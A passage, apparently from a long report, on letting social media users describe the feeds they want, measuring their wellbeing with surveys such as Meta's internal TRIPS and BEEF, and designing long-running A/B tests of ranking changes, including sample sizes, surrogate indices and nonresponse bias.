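Unlike CTRL-Rec, Bonsai doesn't use people's clicks, so it misses any preferences they leave out of their description. Also unlike CTRL-Rec, it runs a language model on every post, which El Malki and colleagues accept is too slow and expensive for a large platform. But Bonsai also uses the description to help choose the sources, so it does more than reorder a list that somebody else has made.

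Fifteen Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Other people compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged that 70 per cent were relevant and 7 per cent should have been excluded. One participant with long experience of building feeds said that Bonsai had let them do in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours.

Four of the participants went on to put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile. Five made a few edits and were content to stop there. The other six were not satisfied with their first feed, and either gave it up or had more success with a different one. One of these six had asked for accounts near where they lived, but the system had no location data and didn't make this clear. The participants were volunteers interested in the subject, so typical users would probably give up sooner.

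### What platforms let people say

Threads, Meta's rival to X, introduced a feature called Dear Algo in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand in early 2026. As The Indian Express' *No more menu diving* explains, a user publishes a post that starts with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Threads then adjusts their feed for three days. Anyone can read the request and repost it to make the same change to their own feed. Users can also look up their active requests and cancel them early, according to Social Media Today, a trade news site. Meta says it made the requests public to help people discover popular topics and join conversations.

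Instagram, also owned by Meta, gives users less freedom to describe what they want, but their choices last longer. Its Your Algorithm feature shows people the topics the system has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove some. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing it for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Editing an inferred list is easier than starting from an empty box. But at that stage users could choose only topics, so somebody could ask for history but not for "long, careful history, even though I usually skip it". According to the headline of Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, people also couldn't use it to get more posts from accounts they follow.

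Instagram was working on further changes by the end of June. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes plans to let people open the topic list by pulling down the home screen, and perhaps to offer it between Reels. *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (MediaPost, 2026) reports tests of new ways to choose types of content.

When Dear Algo came out, Social Media Today mentioned that YouTube had recently launched something similar and that X was using its chatbot, Grok, to help people refine their interests. El Malki and colleagues quote an earlier, broader promise by Elon Musk, who runs X, that users would be able to adjust their feeds "just by asking Grok". If X delivers this, its users could state conditions and exceptions that Instagram's topic list can't express.

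### Is a written request a considered preference?

Written requests have a clear advantage over behaviour because people can stop worrying about how their behaviour will be interpreted. One Bonsai participant was pleased to like, reply and repost without wondering whether it would spoil their feed. Others said they followed certain colleagues out of politeness and didn't particularly want to read their posts. With written requests, a user can reply to a repellent post because she thinks somebody should, without asking for more posts like it.

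Written requests can also describe a mix of posts that people would not get by judging posts one at a time. When researchers rebuilt Twitter feeds from users' answers about individual tweets, posts from the other political side mostly disappeared. A user can ask in one sentence for respectful posts by people she disagrees with. Many users may not do this, though, and a few Bonsai participants worried that they would only build themselves a tighter echo chamber.

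But a written request can be as unreflective as a tap, such as "Show me people falling off things" typed at midnight. Many of the requests in the film study were passing wishes, which is reasonable because the participants were looking for something to watch. A platform would learn more about considered preferences if it asked people what they want from their feed in general, when they aren't scrolling.

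Some people also know what they want but can't put it into words. One Bonsai participant tried to describe their own sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another was tired of posts that recommended tools but were not quite advertisements, and never found a way to define them. Several wanted to point to examples instead. That would be a sensible addition, but as with the button, the system would have to guess which feature of the example matters.

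One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict because it was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict could not tune it out. Having to write the request may have made them reflect and decide that they preferred to keep seeing the news. Or they may still have wanted a rest from it and been ashamed to say so. A platform can't tell which from an empty text box, so it shouldn't treat the absence of a request as consent to the present feed.

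Publishing requests makes this worse. Joanna probably wouldn't want to tell everyone on Threads that posts about death frighten her. People who write requests in public may choose ones that reflect well on them, much as they like a post partly to send its author a message. But reposting lets people who can't put a request into words use someone else's.

Requests also go out of date at very different speeds. Three days is about right for a basketball final or a television series that a user hasn't caught up with, but far too short for a lasting wish. Joanna would have to publish her request about 122 times a year to keep it in force. A permanent request can last too long, since someone who asked for election news in October may be sick of it by December. The simplest solution is to let people choose how long a request lasts and remind them occasionally of the ones still running. The reminders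 would also let users reconsider aspirations they haven't acted on, such as a request for articles on pension reform from someone who has skipped every one since March.

### Control or reassurance?

Social Media Today is sceptical of both Meta tools. It argues that people demand control but don't use it, because they really want to open an app and find something good. In its view, the tools help Meta mainly by calming complaints, and the company is betting that few people will change enough to affect how much they use the app. El Malki and colleagues have a similar worry about "user agency theatre", in which companies point to rarely used features while leaving their profitable algorithms unchanged.

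Low use of older controls supports the sceptics, and so does the Bonsai participant who wanted more control but also wanted to "continue to be lazy". But Social Media Today makes its prediction without figures on how many people use Dear Algo or Your Algorithm, and people used the older controls much more once they were easier to find. Instagram's tests of ways to open its topic list from the home screen also suggest that it doesn't want the list to go unused.

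Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues for the tools by saying that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this stopped working as recommendations took over. "The conversation with the system became one-sided", he says, because it learns from what people tap and watch but they can't tell it what they want. He thinks this partly explains people's unease about social media, which he attributes less to the posts than to the feeling that the experience is happening to them. He expects that within a few years AI will let people reshape the whole app as well as its ranking.

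His diagnosis is plausible, and he had little to gain by admitting that his own product had taken away a useful tool. He said people had lost the ability to shape their feeds by following accounts. The version of Your Algorithm that reached the main feed that month didn't restore that ability, because people still couldn't ask for more posts from the accounts they followed.

A tool can both reassure people and give them real control, but they would feel just as reassured if the platform ignored what they wrote, at least until they noticed. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to evaluate these tools. A week after people make a request, it would be more informative to show a random sample of them a few posts from their feed and ask whether this was what they had meant.

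## Can wellbeing be measured by asking users?

A user can get exactly the feed she asked for without her life improving. To find out whether it improves, platforms need user-level surveys, with questions about a visit, the platform or the user's life rather than a single post. The table orders possible questions by how directly they concern the feed, starting with a question about one post for comparison.

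| Subject of the question | Example | Effect of ranking changes on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One post | "Is this post worth your time?" | Often a few per cent |
| One session | "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" | Few published results |
| Experiences over a week or a month | "Have you ever felt worse about yourself because of other peoples' posts on Instagram?" | Often large enough to detect |
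| The platform | Whether Facebook "cares about you" | Seldom large enough to detect |
| Life as a whole | "The conditions of my life are excellent" (agree or disagree) | Usually under 0.05 SD |

Ranking affects users' answers about their sessions more directly than their answers about their lives. Suppose a ranking change cuts the number of hostile posts a user sees by 0.5 standard deviations (SD). If each SD fewer hostile posts raises her rating of her sessions by 0.3 SD, that rating rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 SD. If each SD increase in that rating raises her life satisfaction by 0.1 SD, her life satisfaction rises by only 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 SD. These figures are invented, but a person's job, health and family usually affect her reported life satisfaction far more than her feed does.

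Answers near the bottom are more informative about wellbeing, though. Someone may highly rate every video she watched on an evening when she would have been better off asleep.

Session surveys fall in between. YouTube's 2023 survey let people tick complaints such as too many clickbait videos, too many celebrity videos or too few videos from new channels. Ratings of single videos could miss these problems, since someone may like each celebrity video but find ten in a row too many. Cunningham and colleagues report that other platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one. This gives people time to reflect, but it misses anyone who disliked the session so much that they never came back.

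### Meta's surveys of bad experiences

Much of what the public knows about surveys of specific experiences comes from Meta's internal documents. Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, returned in 2019 as a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023) collects papers from that second period. Béjar isn't a neutral source, since he has testified for US states suing Meta over child safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Meta rejects the states' claims. It has also said that its internal slides highlight the worst results because the research is meant to find things to improve (Facebook, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*).

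Meta's Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) covered bullying, nudity, misinformation, fake accounts and similar problems on Facebook and Instagram. According to an internal page in Béjar's collection, the team tracked for each problem the share of people who had experienced it in the past seven days, the share who had heard of it happening to others, and how intense it was for those who had experienced it.

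People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". The team left the middle answer out of its estimates, but offering it made the estimates more accurate, because without it someone who was bullied a month ago might say yes just to get the incident counted.

TRIPS focused on problems that broke Meta's rules. Béjar's team wanted to let users define what counted as a bad experience, which led to a second survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Instagram ran it in the summer of 2021. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports almost 240,000 respondents.

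According to the slides from Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, each person answered questions on five issues chosen at random from a list of 22, which kept the survey short while covering the whole list. Those who had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week then answered follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened, how they felt, how long the feeling lasted and whether it put them off posting. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a live news recommender whose researchers save their unpaid users' time by measuring each aspect of their experience with a single question from an established scale.

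In BEEF, 51.6 per cent of respondents said that in the past week they had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. In an email to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, Béjar described this as 51 per cent of users having had "a bad or harmful experience". That makes the result sound worse than it was, because the 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash. But since nobody answered questions about more than five, the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher.

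The email also contained figures for users aged 13 to 15: 21.8 per cent had been bullied, 39.4 per cent had felt worse about themselves through comparison with others, and 24.4 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances. According to Béjar's notes, these are percentages of those who had reported some bad experience, not of everyone that age. Since 54.1 per cent of the age group had reported one, the figures work out at about 12, 21 and 13 per cent of all respondents aged 13 to 15. These lower figures fit the results by gender in Instagram's slides, where 27.4 per cent of girls and 14.6 per cent of boys aged 13 to 15 reported negative comparison, and 8.6 per cent of girls and 14.4 per cent of boys reported being bullied.

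### What classifiers miss

Platforms also measure harm with classifiers, models that learn from human labels to recognise content such as harassment. They make mistakes, and the company's definition of harassment may be narrower than the user's. Even a perfect classifier with a sensible definition may lack context. If a boy posts a picture of a sandwich under a classmate's photos every day, only the two of them may know that it refers to her weight. In BEEF, 14.6 per cent of people who had been bullied knew the person responsible offline, compared with 2.1 per cent of those who had received unwanted advances.

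Béjar gave Zuckerberg the example of his own 16-year-old daughter, who had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her a great deal but was far from breaking Instagram's rules.

User reports don't fill the gap either. By Béjar's figures, 1 per cent of people with a bad experience report it, and Instagram removes the content in 2 per cent of those cases, or one removal for every 5,000 such people. People more often block or mute the account than report it.

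Surveys can also show changes in how severe an experience is. In 2020, Instagram compared users who had recent product changes with a holdout group and found that the changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not its prevalence. A count of rule-breaking comments could easily have missed that improvement.

Self-reports have their own weaknesses. People misremember dates, and some call a post misleading because they disagree with it. In a 2025 deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram*. These weaknesses are a good reason not to use survey answers to decide whether a particular post broke the rules, but they don't justify ignoring thousands of people who say that strangers are sending them sexual messages.

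### Counting people and counting views

Béjar told a New Mexico court in February 2026 that Meta's public statistics were misleading. According to Newsmax's *Ex-Meta Exec* (2026), which relays the New York Post, an internal survey found that 16.3 per cent of users had seen nudity or sexual activity on Instagram within a week. Meta's public report put such content at 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of views.

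These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one counts people and the other counts views. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees 700 a week. If 0.025 per cent of views contain nudity, and everyone is equally likely to come across it, the chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

The close match is partly luck. Some people see much more nudity than others, which lowers the share who see any. But survey respondents may also count images that break no rule or that arrive in private messages, and Mosseri said most sexually explicit images were sent that way.

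The same caution applies to Béjar's testimony in the Oakland trial in August 2026. UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often* (2026), relaying the BBC, reports that he said teenagers could encounter graphic and violent content 100 to 400 times more often than Meta's data indicated. If he divided the share of people who saw such content by its share of views, the ratio doesn't show that Meta undercounted. Still, few readers of "0.02 per cent" would guess that about one user in six had seen nudity that week. Publishing both figures would have prevented the misunderstanding.

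### Comparing platforms

Researchers can ask about experiences without a company's help. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, follows a nationally representative panel of American adults, with a sample of 1,965. For each service they use, participants say whether in the past 28 days they have

- experienced something that affected them negatively
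- seen content they consider bad for the world
- had a meaningful connection with others
- learned something useful or important.

Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* summarises six rounds of the survey from March 2023 to January 2025. In the last round, 33 per cent of X's users and 25 per cent of Facebook's had seen content they thought was bad for the world, the two highest rates among 16 services. About half of YouTube's users had learned something useful. Most users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messages had felt a meaningful connection.

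Surveys need to ask about good experiences as well as bad ones. X had the highest rate of negative experiences in nearly every round, yet the share of its users who had learned something useful rose over the two years. A company that tracked only harms could improve its score by removing everything upsetting, including much of the news.

The index can't show that a service caused these experiences. People mostly text their friends and family, so they would probably feel more connected when texting, whatever the software did. The sample is also too small to detect modest changes on less popular services. For Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, the share of users who had learned something useful rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the margin of error was 8.1.

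### What experiments have found

Experiments are better at separating a feed's effects from differences between its users. BEEF included an experiment in which Instagram also surveyed a holdout group that hadn't received its wellbeing team's recent changes. People who had the changes reported fewer violent or disturbing images that bothered them and less difficulty posting, but more concern about how Instagram might use their data. For issues that no team was working on, Instagram surveyed only people who had the changes, so it couldn't tell whether fixing one problem had made a neglected one worse.

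Answers to broader questions have changed much less in response to changes in ranking. In 2018 Facebook reorganised its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. Compared with a holdout group, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. According to an internal document from 2019, changes this large had statistically non-significant or barely significant effects on users' ratings of their satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed people who were important to them. Another document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

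Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those in a six-month holdout. The sample was large enough that a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would probably have shown up, even if only a tenth of the people were in the holdout. But both groups were using Facebook, so the result doesn't show whether Facebook itself was good for them.

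Instagram's test of hiding like counts was aimed more directly at wellbeing. It reduced reported negative comparison by 2 per cent and had no effect on general wellbeing. If the 2 per cent was a relative fall and applied equally to the girls aged 13 to 15 in BEEF, the share of them reporting negative comparison would drop from 27.4 to about 26.9 per cent, a difference of about one girl in 180.

Instagram's test of hiding likes may have been too weak to help much, because people could still see the likes on their own posts, which they presumably worry about most. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, Grosser objects that Instagram left all its other counts in place, and suggests that a company hoping to find no effect would design a test like this. *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* (Abril, 2021) reported that in April 2021 Instagram began testing an option that let users choose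 whether to hide likes.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes usually shift broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. This figure is less certain for wellbeing, because much of the published evidence they cite for it concerns political attitudes such as polarisation. The results of the two Meta tests are consistent with it, however.

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is small for one person but not necessarily for a population. On a ten-point life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, it equals 0.1 points. The average would rise by that much if one person in ten gained a full point and nobody else changed. On a platform with a billion users, one in ten is 100 million people.

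### Leaving the platform altogether

Experiments in which people leave a platform offer a comparison for the size of these effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, had people deactivate one of the two apps for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while control groups deactivated for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 SD relative to their controls, and people who stayed off Instagram by 0.041 SD. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) notes that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing several hypotheses.

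If five extra weeks without Facebook improve people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD, it is unsurprising that rearranging the posts has effects too small for most surveys to detect. That improvement could be even smaller outside an election campaign, which may be an unusually good time to be off Facebook.

Better ranking could improve emotional state by more than the 0.06 SD gained from leaving Facebook, because leaving removes the good along with the bad. Suppose upsetting posts lower someone's emotional state by 0.10 SD and contact with friends raises it by 0.04. Leaving would then improve it by 0.06, while a feed that removed only the upsetting posts would improve it by 0.10.

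### What an average can hide

A change can have almost no average effect and still matter a great deal to a few people. If it makes one user in twenty worse off by 0.4 standard deviations and doesn't affect the others, the average falls by only 0.02. Showing everyone more diet videos could have this effect, given the risk to people with eating disorders.

Common Sense Media's *Double-Edged Sword* (2024) calls this differential susceptibility, meaning people respond differently to the same platform even when they see the same content. People also often see different content. According to PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*, paediatric experts who reviewed research on Instagram noted that psychologically vulnerable teenagers may see disproportionately more harmful material. These differences multiply, so a teenager who sees twice as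 many harmful posts as her friends and reacts three times as strongly to each suffers six times the effect.

Practitioners disagree about how common large differences between groups are. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often saw such differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought that most changes had fairly similar proportional effects on everyone. Allcott and colleagues found signs that the Instagram effect came from women under 25 and the Facebook effect from people over 35. They rightly label this analysis exploratory, since testing 20 subgroups at the usual 5 per cent threshold can be expected to produce about one false positive. A platform could avoid much of this problem by naming the groups it is worried about before the test and surveying more people in them.

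Experiments that randomise individuals can also miss effects on people outside the treatment group. If a new ranking makes half the pupils in a school less likely to write cruel comments, the other half will receive fewer too. Both groups become happier, so the difference between them understates the benefit. Publishers may also change what they produce to suit a new ranking, which affects all their readers.

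Some effects may be slow. Six weeks might be enough to change someone's mood, but probably not to end one of her friendships or make her dislike her body. An effect can even reverse after most experiments would have ended, as the effect on activity did when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking.

### What to do with the scores

Ranking posts by their predicted effect on wellbeing is the most ambitious use of these answers, and probably the least practical. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees 4,200 in six weeks. If the whole selection improves her wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the average post contributes about 0.00001 SD, which is far too little to detect from a few survey answers. The TRIPS team hoped to find a way to attribute answers to particular pieces of content, which is much easier for "I saw a disturbing image" than for "I feel low".

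Such a system would also need to estimate each user's mental state. A model that identifies lonely or depressed users could direct them to support, but it would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them something. Stray and colleagues describe a similar conflict over physical illness, where privacy is a reason for a platform not to try to infer whether someone has a disease, even though early information might help them.

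Even accurate predictions could make the feed worse. The woman whose home country is at war would give more cheerful answers if the platform hid the reports from the front, but she has reasons for wanting to read them. A platform could also raise its average by losing its unhappiest users. If 100 of 1,000 users are unhappy and half of those leave, the unhappy share falls from 10 to 5.3 per cent although nobody feels better. To avoid this mistake in an experiment, researchers have to survey everyone they assigned to each group, including those who have left.

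People also disagree about what wellbeing is. Stray and colleagues note that the word can mean positive subjective experience or serve as an umbrella for many other values. A feed ranked for good mood might favour comedy, while one ranked for personal growth might favour difficult lectures. The choice of definition also affects other people, because citizens who avoid all upsetting news may be happier but less useful to their neighbours. A company that ranked by a single wellbeing score would settle these questions for all its users.

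Asking users is more useful for guiding product decisions, provided that the questions are specific. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works": reducing teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers was feasible, but raising their general wellbeing was very hard. A team could set a target for reducing unwanted contact, measure progress against a holdout, and refuse to launch changes that increase such contact. Some complaints make poor targets, though. In BEEF, 53.5 per cent of the larger creators and 25.7 per cent of non-creators felt that too few people saw their posts. They are competing for the same viewers, so no ranking could satisfy them all.

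Measures of life satisfaction and mental health are more useful as warnings of harm. A company could take them once or twice a year in a long-running holdout, with extra respondents from groups it has reason to worry about, and investigate any decline. Because these measures move so little, they would detect only large or concentrated harms. Finding no decline would not prove that the feed was safe, especially for people too unwell to answer the survey.

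## How can a platform test a feedback channel on its own users?

An app might ask a random sample of its users each week, "Was the time you spent here in the past seven days well spent?" Its engineers want to rank posts using predictions of the answers. Each answer covers a week of posts, so their model has to learn which kinds of posts filled the weeks that people rated highly, then score each candidate post by how much seeing more posts like it would improve the answer. The model could easily mistake correlation for causation. For example, people may see more photos of friends when they are on holiday, and the holiday may be why they enjoy scrolling more. An A/B test can show whether the new ranking is better for people than the old one.

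### Setting up the comparison

The test needs two arms. Both get the weekly question, but only the treatment arm gets the new ranking. If the control arm never saw the question, a difference between the arms could come from the ranking or from the question itself, which may make people think about how they use the app. A small third arm without the question could measure the question's effect separately. The model should learn from the answers of users outside the test, so that nothing that happens in the arms changes it.

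The team should draw the test groups from everyone who used the app in the previous three months, and keep each account in the same group throughout. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, warns that short experiments can over-represent very active users and miss people who don't open the app during the test.

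The team also has to write down in advance which result will decide the launch. It can't be the weekly answer, because the engineers built the ranking to raise that. It also can't be time spent or the number of visits. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, and later they stop using the search engine. The plan below therefore uses a question that the ranking model never learns from.

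| Outcome | Whom the team measures | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| "In the past seven days, how often did the app keep you from something you wanted to do?" | A random sample of each arm, by email, in weeks 11 and 12 | Decides the launch |
| Weekly "well spent" answer | A random sample of each arm, every week | Shows whether the new ranking works as intended |
| Days active | Everyone in each arm | No launch if it falls by more than 0.5% |
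| Bullying and unwanted contact in the past week | A random sample of each arm, every week | A clear rise stops the test |

The team can reach people who have stopped using the app by emailing them the deciding question. A dull feed would also do well on this question, because nobody would stay long enough to miss anything. The limit on lost active days guards against that, but it protects the company more than users, since some users may want to use the app on slightly fewer days.

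### How many people does the test need?

The number depends on the smallest effect the team wants to detect. By convention, a test should have a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect of the chosen size (the power). With two equal arms and an effect of d SD, this requires

respondents per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

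The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Since d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

| Effect (SD) | Same effect on a yes/no question with 50% yes | Respondents per arm | Invitations per arm at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 points | 1,570 | 78,500 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 point | 39,200 | 1.96 million |
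| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 157,000 | 7.85 million |

Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, so a test designed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD would probably miss a real one. Designing it to detect 0.02 SD means inviting about four million people across the two arms. Only large platforms can do that, and even there the test competes with thousands of other tests for users.

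If payment and reminders raised the response rate to 50 per cent, the team would need to invite only 78,400 people per arm. The two arms together would then produce 78,400 answers, which would cost $392,000 at $5 each. The team can also adjust for what it knew about each person beforehand. If earlier answers correlate at 0.6 with later ones, adjusting for them removes 0.6² = 36 per cent of the variance, so about 25,100 respondents per arm are enough. But this works only for people who answered both times, and at a 2 per cent response rate there may be very few of them.

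### Effects that take months

Most industry experiments last two weeks or less, according to a 2019 survey of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Participants in their workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, it would reach 28 per cent of its final size after two weeks and 86 per cent after twelve. Detecting it at two weeks would take nearly ten times as many people as at twelve. Nobody has published a similar figure for survey answers, but twelve weeks seems a sensible minimum for this test.

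The direction of an effect can also change over time. The workshop participants thought this was rare, but they named changes to the weight on content quality as one exception, and the proposed ranking is a similar change. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

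A long test mixes two effects. The new ranking changes what people see today, and months of it may also change how they respond to whatever they see. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the two at Google to find out whether people who see poor search ads learn to ignore ads. Their first method was to show the test and control groups the same ads after the test ended. Any remaining difference in how the groups responded had to come from what people had learned during the test.

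That method gives no results until the end, so they added a second group that got the new ads for only one day at a time. Each day they drew this group afresh from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the old ads. On any day, the long-term group and the one-day group saw the same kind of ads and differed only in what they had seen before. People's willingness to click drifted towards a new level over the months. Such studies usually lasted about three months, and partly because of them, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, although short-term tests might have favoured more ads.

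The team with the weekly question could do the same by giving both arms the old ranking in weeks 13 and 14. If the treated users still open the app on more days than the control users, their opinion of the app or their habits have probably changed.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, show why nobody can find such effects by studying one recommendation at a time. In their model, a recommender chooses between "Choc", which is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction over time, and "Kale", which does the opposite. A running total p goes up by 1 for each Kale and down by 1 for each Choc, and before each step the old total shrinks by a factor β, slightly below 1. Satisfaction is then

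s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

where τ sets how strongly satisfaction responds to the total. If someone sees 100 posts a day and half of the past fades in a month, β must be about 0.99977, and p can range from roughly −4,300 to 4,300. One post moves it by 1. The difference between a good and a bad choice therefore disappears in the noise unless the recommender makes the same kind of choice many times in a row, which is the remedy that Mladenov and colleagues propose for learning algorithms. For the same reason, the team should compare two rankings that each stay fixed for the whole twelve weeks. The model is deliberately simple, however, and the paper tests the remedy only on simulated users.

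### Can early results stand in for late ones?

To avoid waiting three months for every decision, platforms often predict the long-term result from early data. This prediction is called a surrogate index. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked how well this would have worked in 200 past tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days, and compared the conclusions with those from the full 63 days.

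The early and 63-day conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because around 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The true agreement may also be a little lower, since the paper reports that 86.5 per cent of the early results were non-significant, which means that at least 7.5 per cent of the conclusions differed. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the early data, 79 per cent were also clear improvements at 63 days. The early data identified 65 per cent of all clear improvements at 63 days and would never have led Netflix to launch a clearly harmful change.

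A company that always has more small changes to try can tolerate missing a third of the improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53 per cent more tests would make up for the misses, and two-week tests could leave room for up to four times as many. A team with a single proposal can't make up for a miss by running more tests.

The Netflix result also depends on predicting an outcome from its own early values, since the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. It is not evidence that two weeks of "well spent" answers can predict whether people will still be using the app in a year, or how they will be doing. Even if the answers predicted those outcomes in the past, they could stop doing so under the new ranking, because it selects posts for their effect on the answers. One workshop participant described the same danger with notifications. Engagement on day 7 may have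 predicted engagement on day 60 in earlier tests, but a team that sends everybody a notification every seventh day will raise day 7 engagement without necessarily affecting day 60.

### When to stop and when to launch

The deciding survey goes out only at the end, so the team can't stop as soon as it likes the result, but it may be tempted to stop early when the weekly answers look good. If the new ranking had no effect, a team that checked the accumulated answers every week for twelve weeks and stopped at the first significant improvement would still declare success about one time in ten, compared with one time in forty for a single check. The plan should therefore allow early stopping only for harm, and only on strong evidence, such as a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand checks. With twelve checks at that threshold, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1.2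 per cent for each outcome.

With 39,200 respondents per arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 0.014 SD either side of the estimate. The team might agree to launch if the whole interval shows an improvement, active days stay within the limit, and no group it named in advance, such as teenagers, does clearly worse. An estimate of 0.020 would pass, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.034. An estimate of 0.005 would fail, but its interval would still exclude an effect as large as 0.020.

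Without a written rule, teams tend to give behaviour more weight than survey answers. The team can count active days for all two million people in each arm but has survey answers from only one in fifty, so its estimate for active days is about seven times as precise. It can then be statistically certain of a trivial loss of activity while still unsure of a worthwhile improvement in people's answers, and the more certain result is much easier to defend in a launch meeting.

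A company can also test the rule itself. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix estimated what several possible launch rules would have achieved in 123 past tests, and adopted a new decision metric as a result. A company that has never asked its users such questions has no past tests to use, so it has good reason to start putting the same few questions into every large test.

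After the launch, the company should keep a small holdout on the old ranking for at least a year. In one long Facebook test, people shown only relevant notifications spent less time at first than the control group, but more after a year. A holdout far smaller than the other group needs only about half as many people as each group in an evenly split test. To detect a difference of 0.02 SD, it would need about 19,600 respondents, or just under a million invitations at a 2 per cent response rate.

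### When the ranking changes who answers

Even when users are randomly assigned to the two arms, the people who answer in one arm can differ from those who answer in the other. Suppose the team invites 100,000 people in each arm, and half of each arm is satisfied, so the new ranking has made no difference. In the control arm, 2 per cent of both the satisfied and the dissatisfied reply, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind. In the treatment arm, the reply rate among satisfied people rises to 2.4 per cent, which gives 1,200 satisfied answers and 1,000 dissatisfied ones. The satisfied share of answers is then 54.5 per cent in the treatment arm, compared with 50 per cent in the control arm. This is a false effect of 0.09 SD, more than four times the real effect the team is looking for, and inviting more people wouldn't remove it.

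Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated this problem at Google. The treatment had no effect on anyone's satisfaction, but 15 per cent of treated users replied, compared with 9 per cent of the others. The raw comparison showed a difference of seven percentage points.

They then tried several corrections. A model that predicts nonrespondents' answers from those of similar respondents was the best at removing the average error. With all the right information about users, its average error was less than 0.1 points, but in a typical single test it was still off by about 6 points, hardly better than the raw comparison, because each test had only around 1,200 answers. With imperfect information about users, which is what any real platform has, the typical error was 10 points, worse than with no correction. Inverse-probability weighting, which some platforms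 use for item-level surveys, removed only about a fifth of the average error.

The team can instead calculate how bad the problem could be. In the example above, the treatment arm has 200 more answers than the control arm. If all 200 extra people were satisfied, removing them leaves 1,000 satisfied out of 2,000, or 50 per cent. If they were all dissatisfied, it leaves 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60 per cent. The effect on people who would have replied under either ranking therefore lies between 0 and 10 points, apart from sampling error. These limits, called Lee bounds, assume that the new ranking didn't stop anyone from replying. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports narrow Lee bounds for a large experiment in which the treatment affected how many people left the platform.

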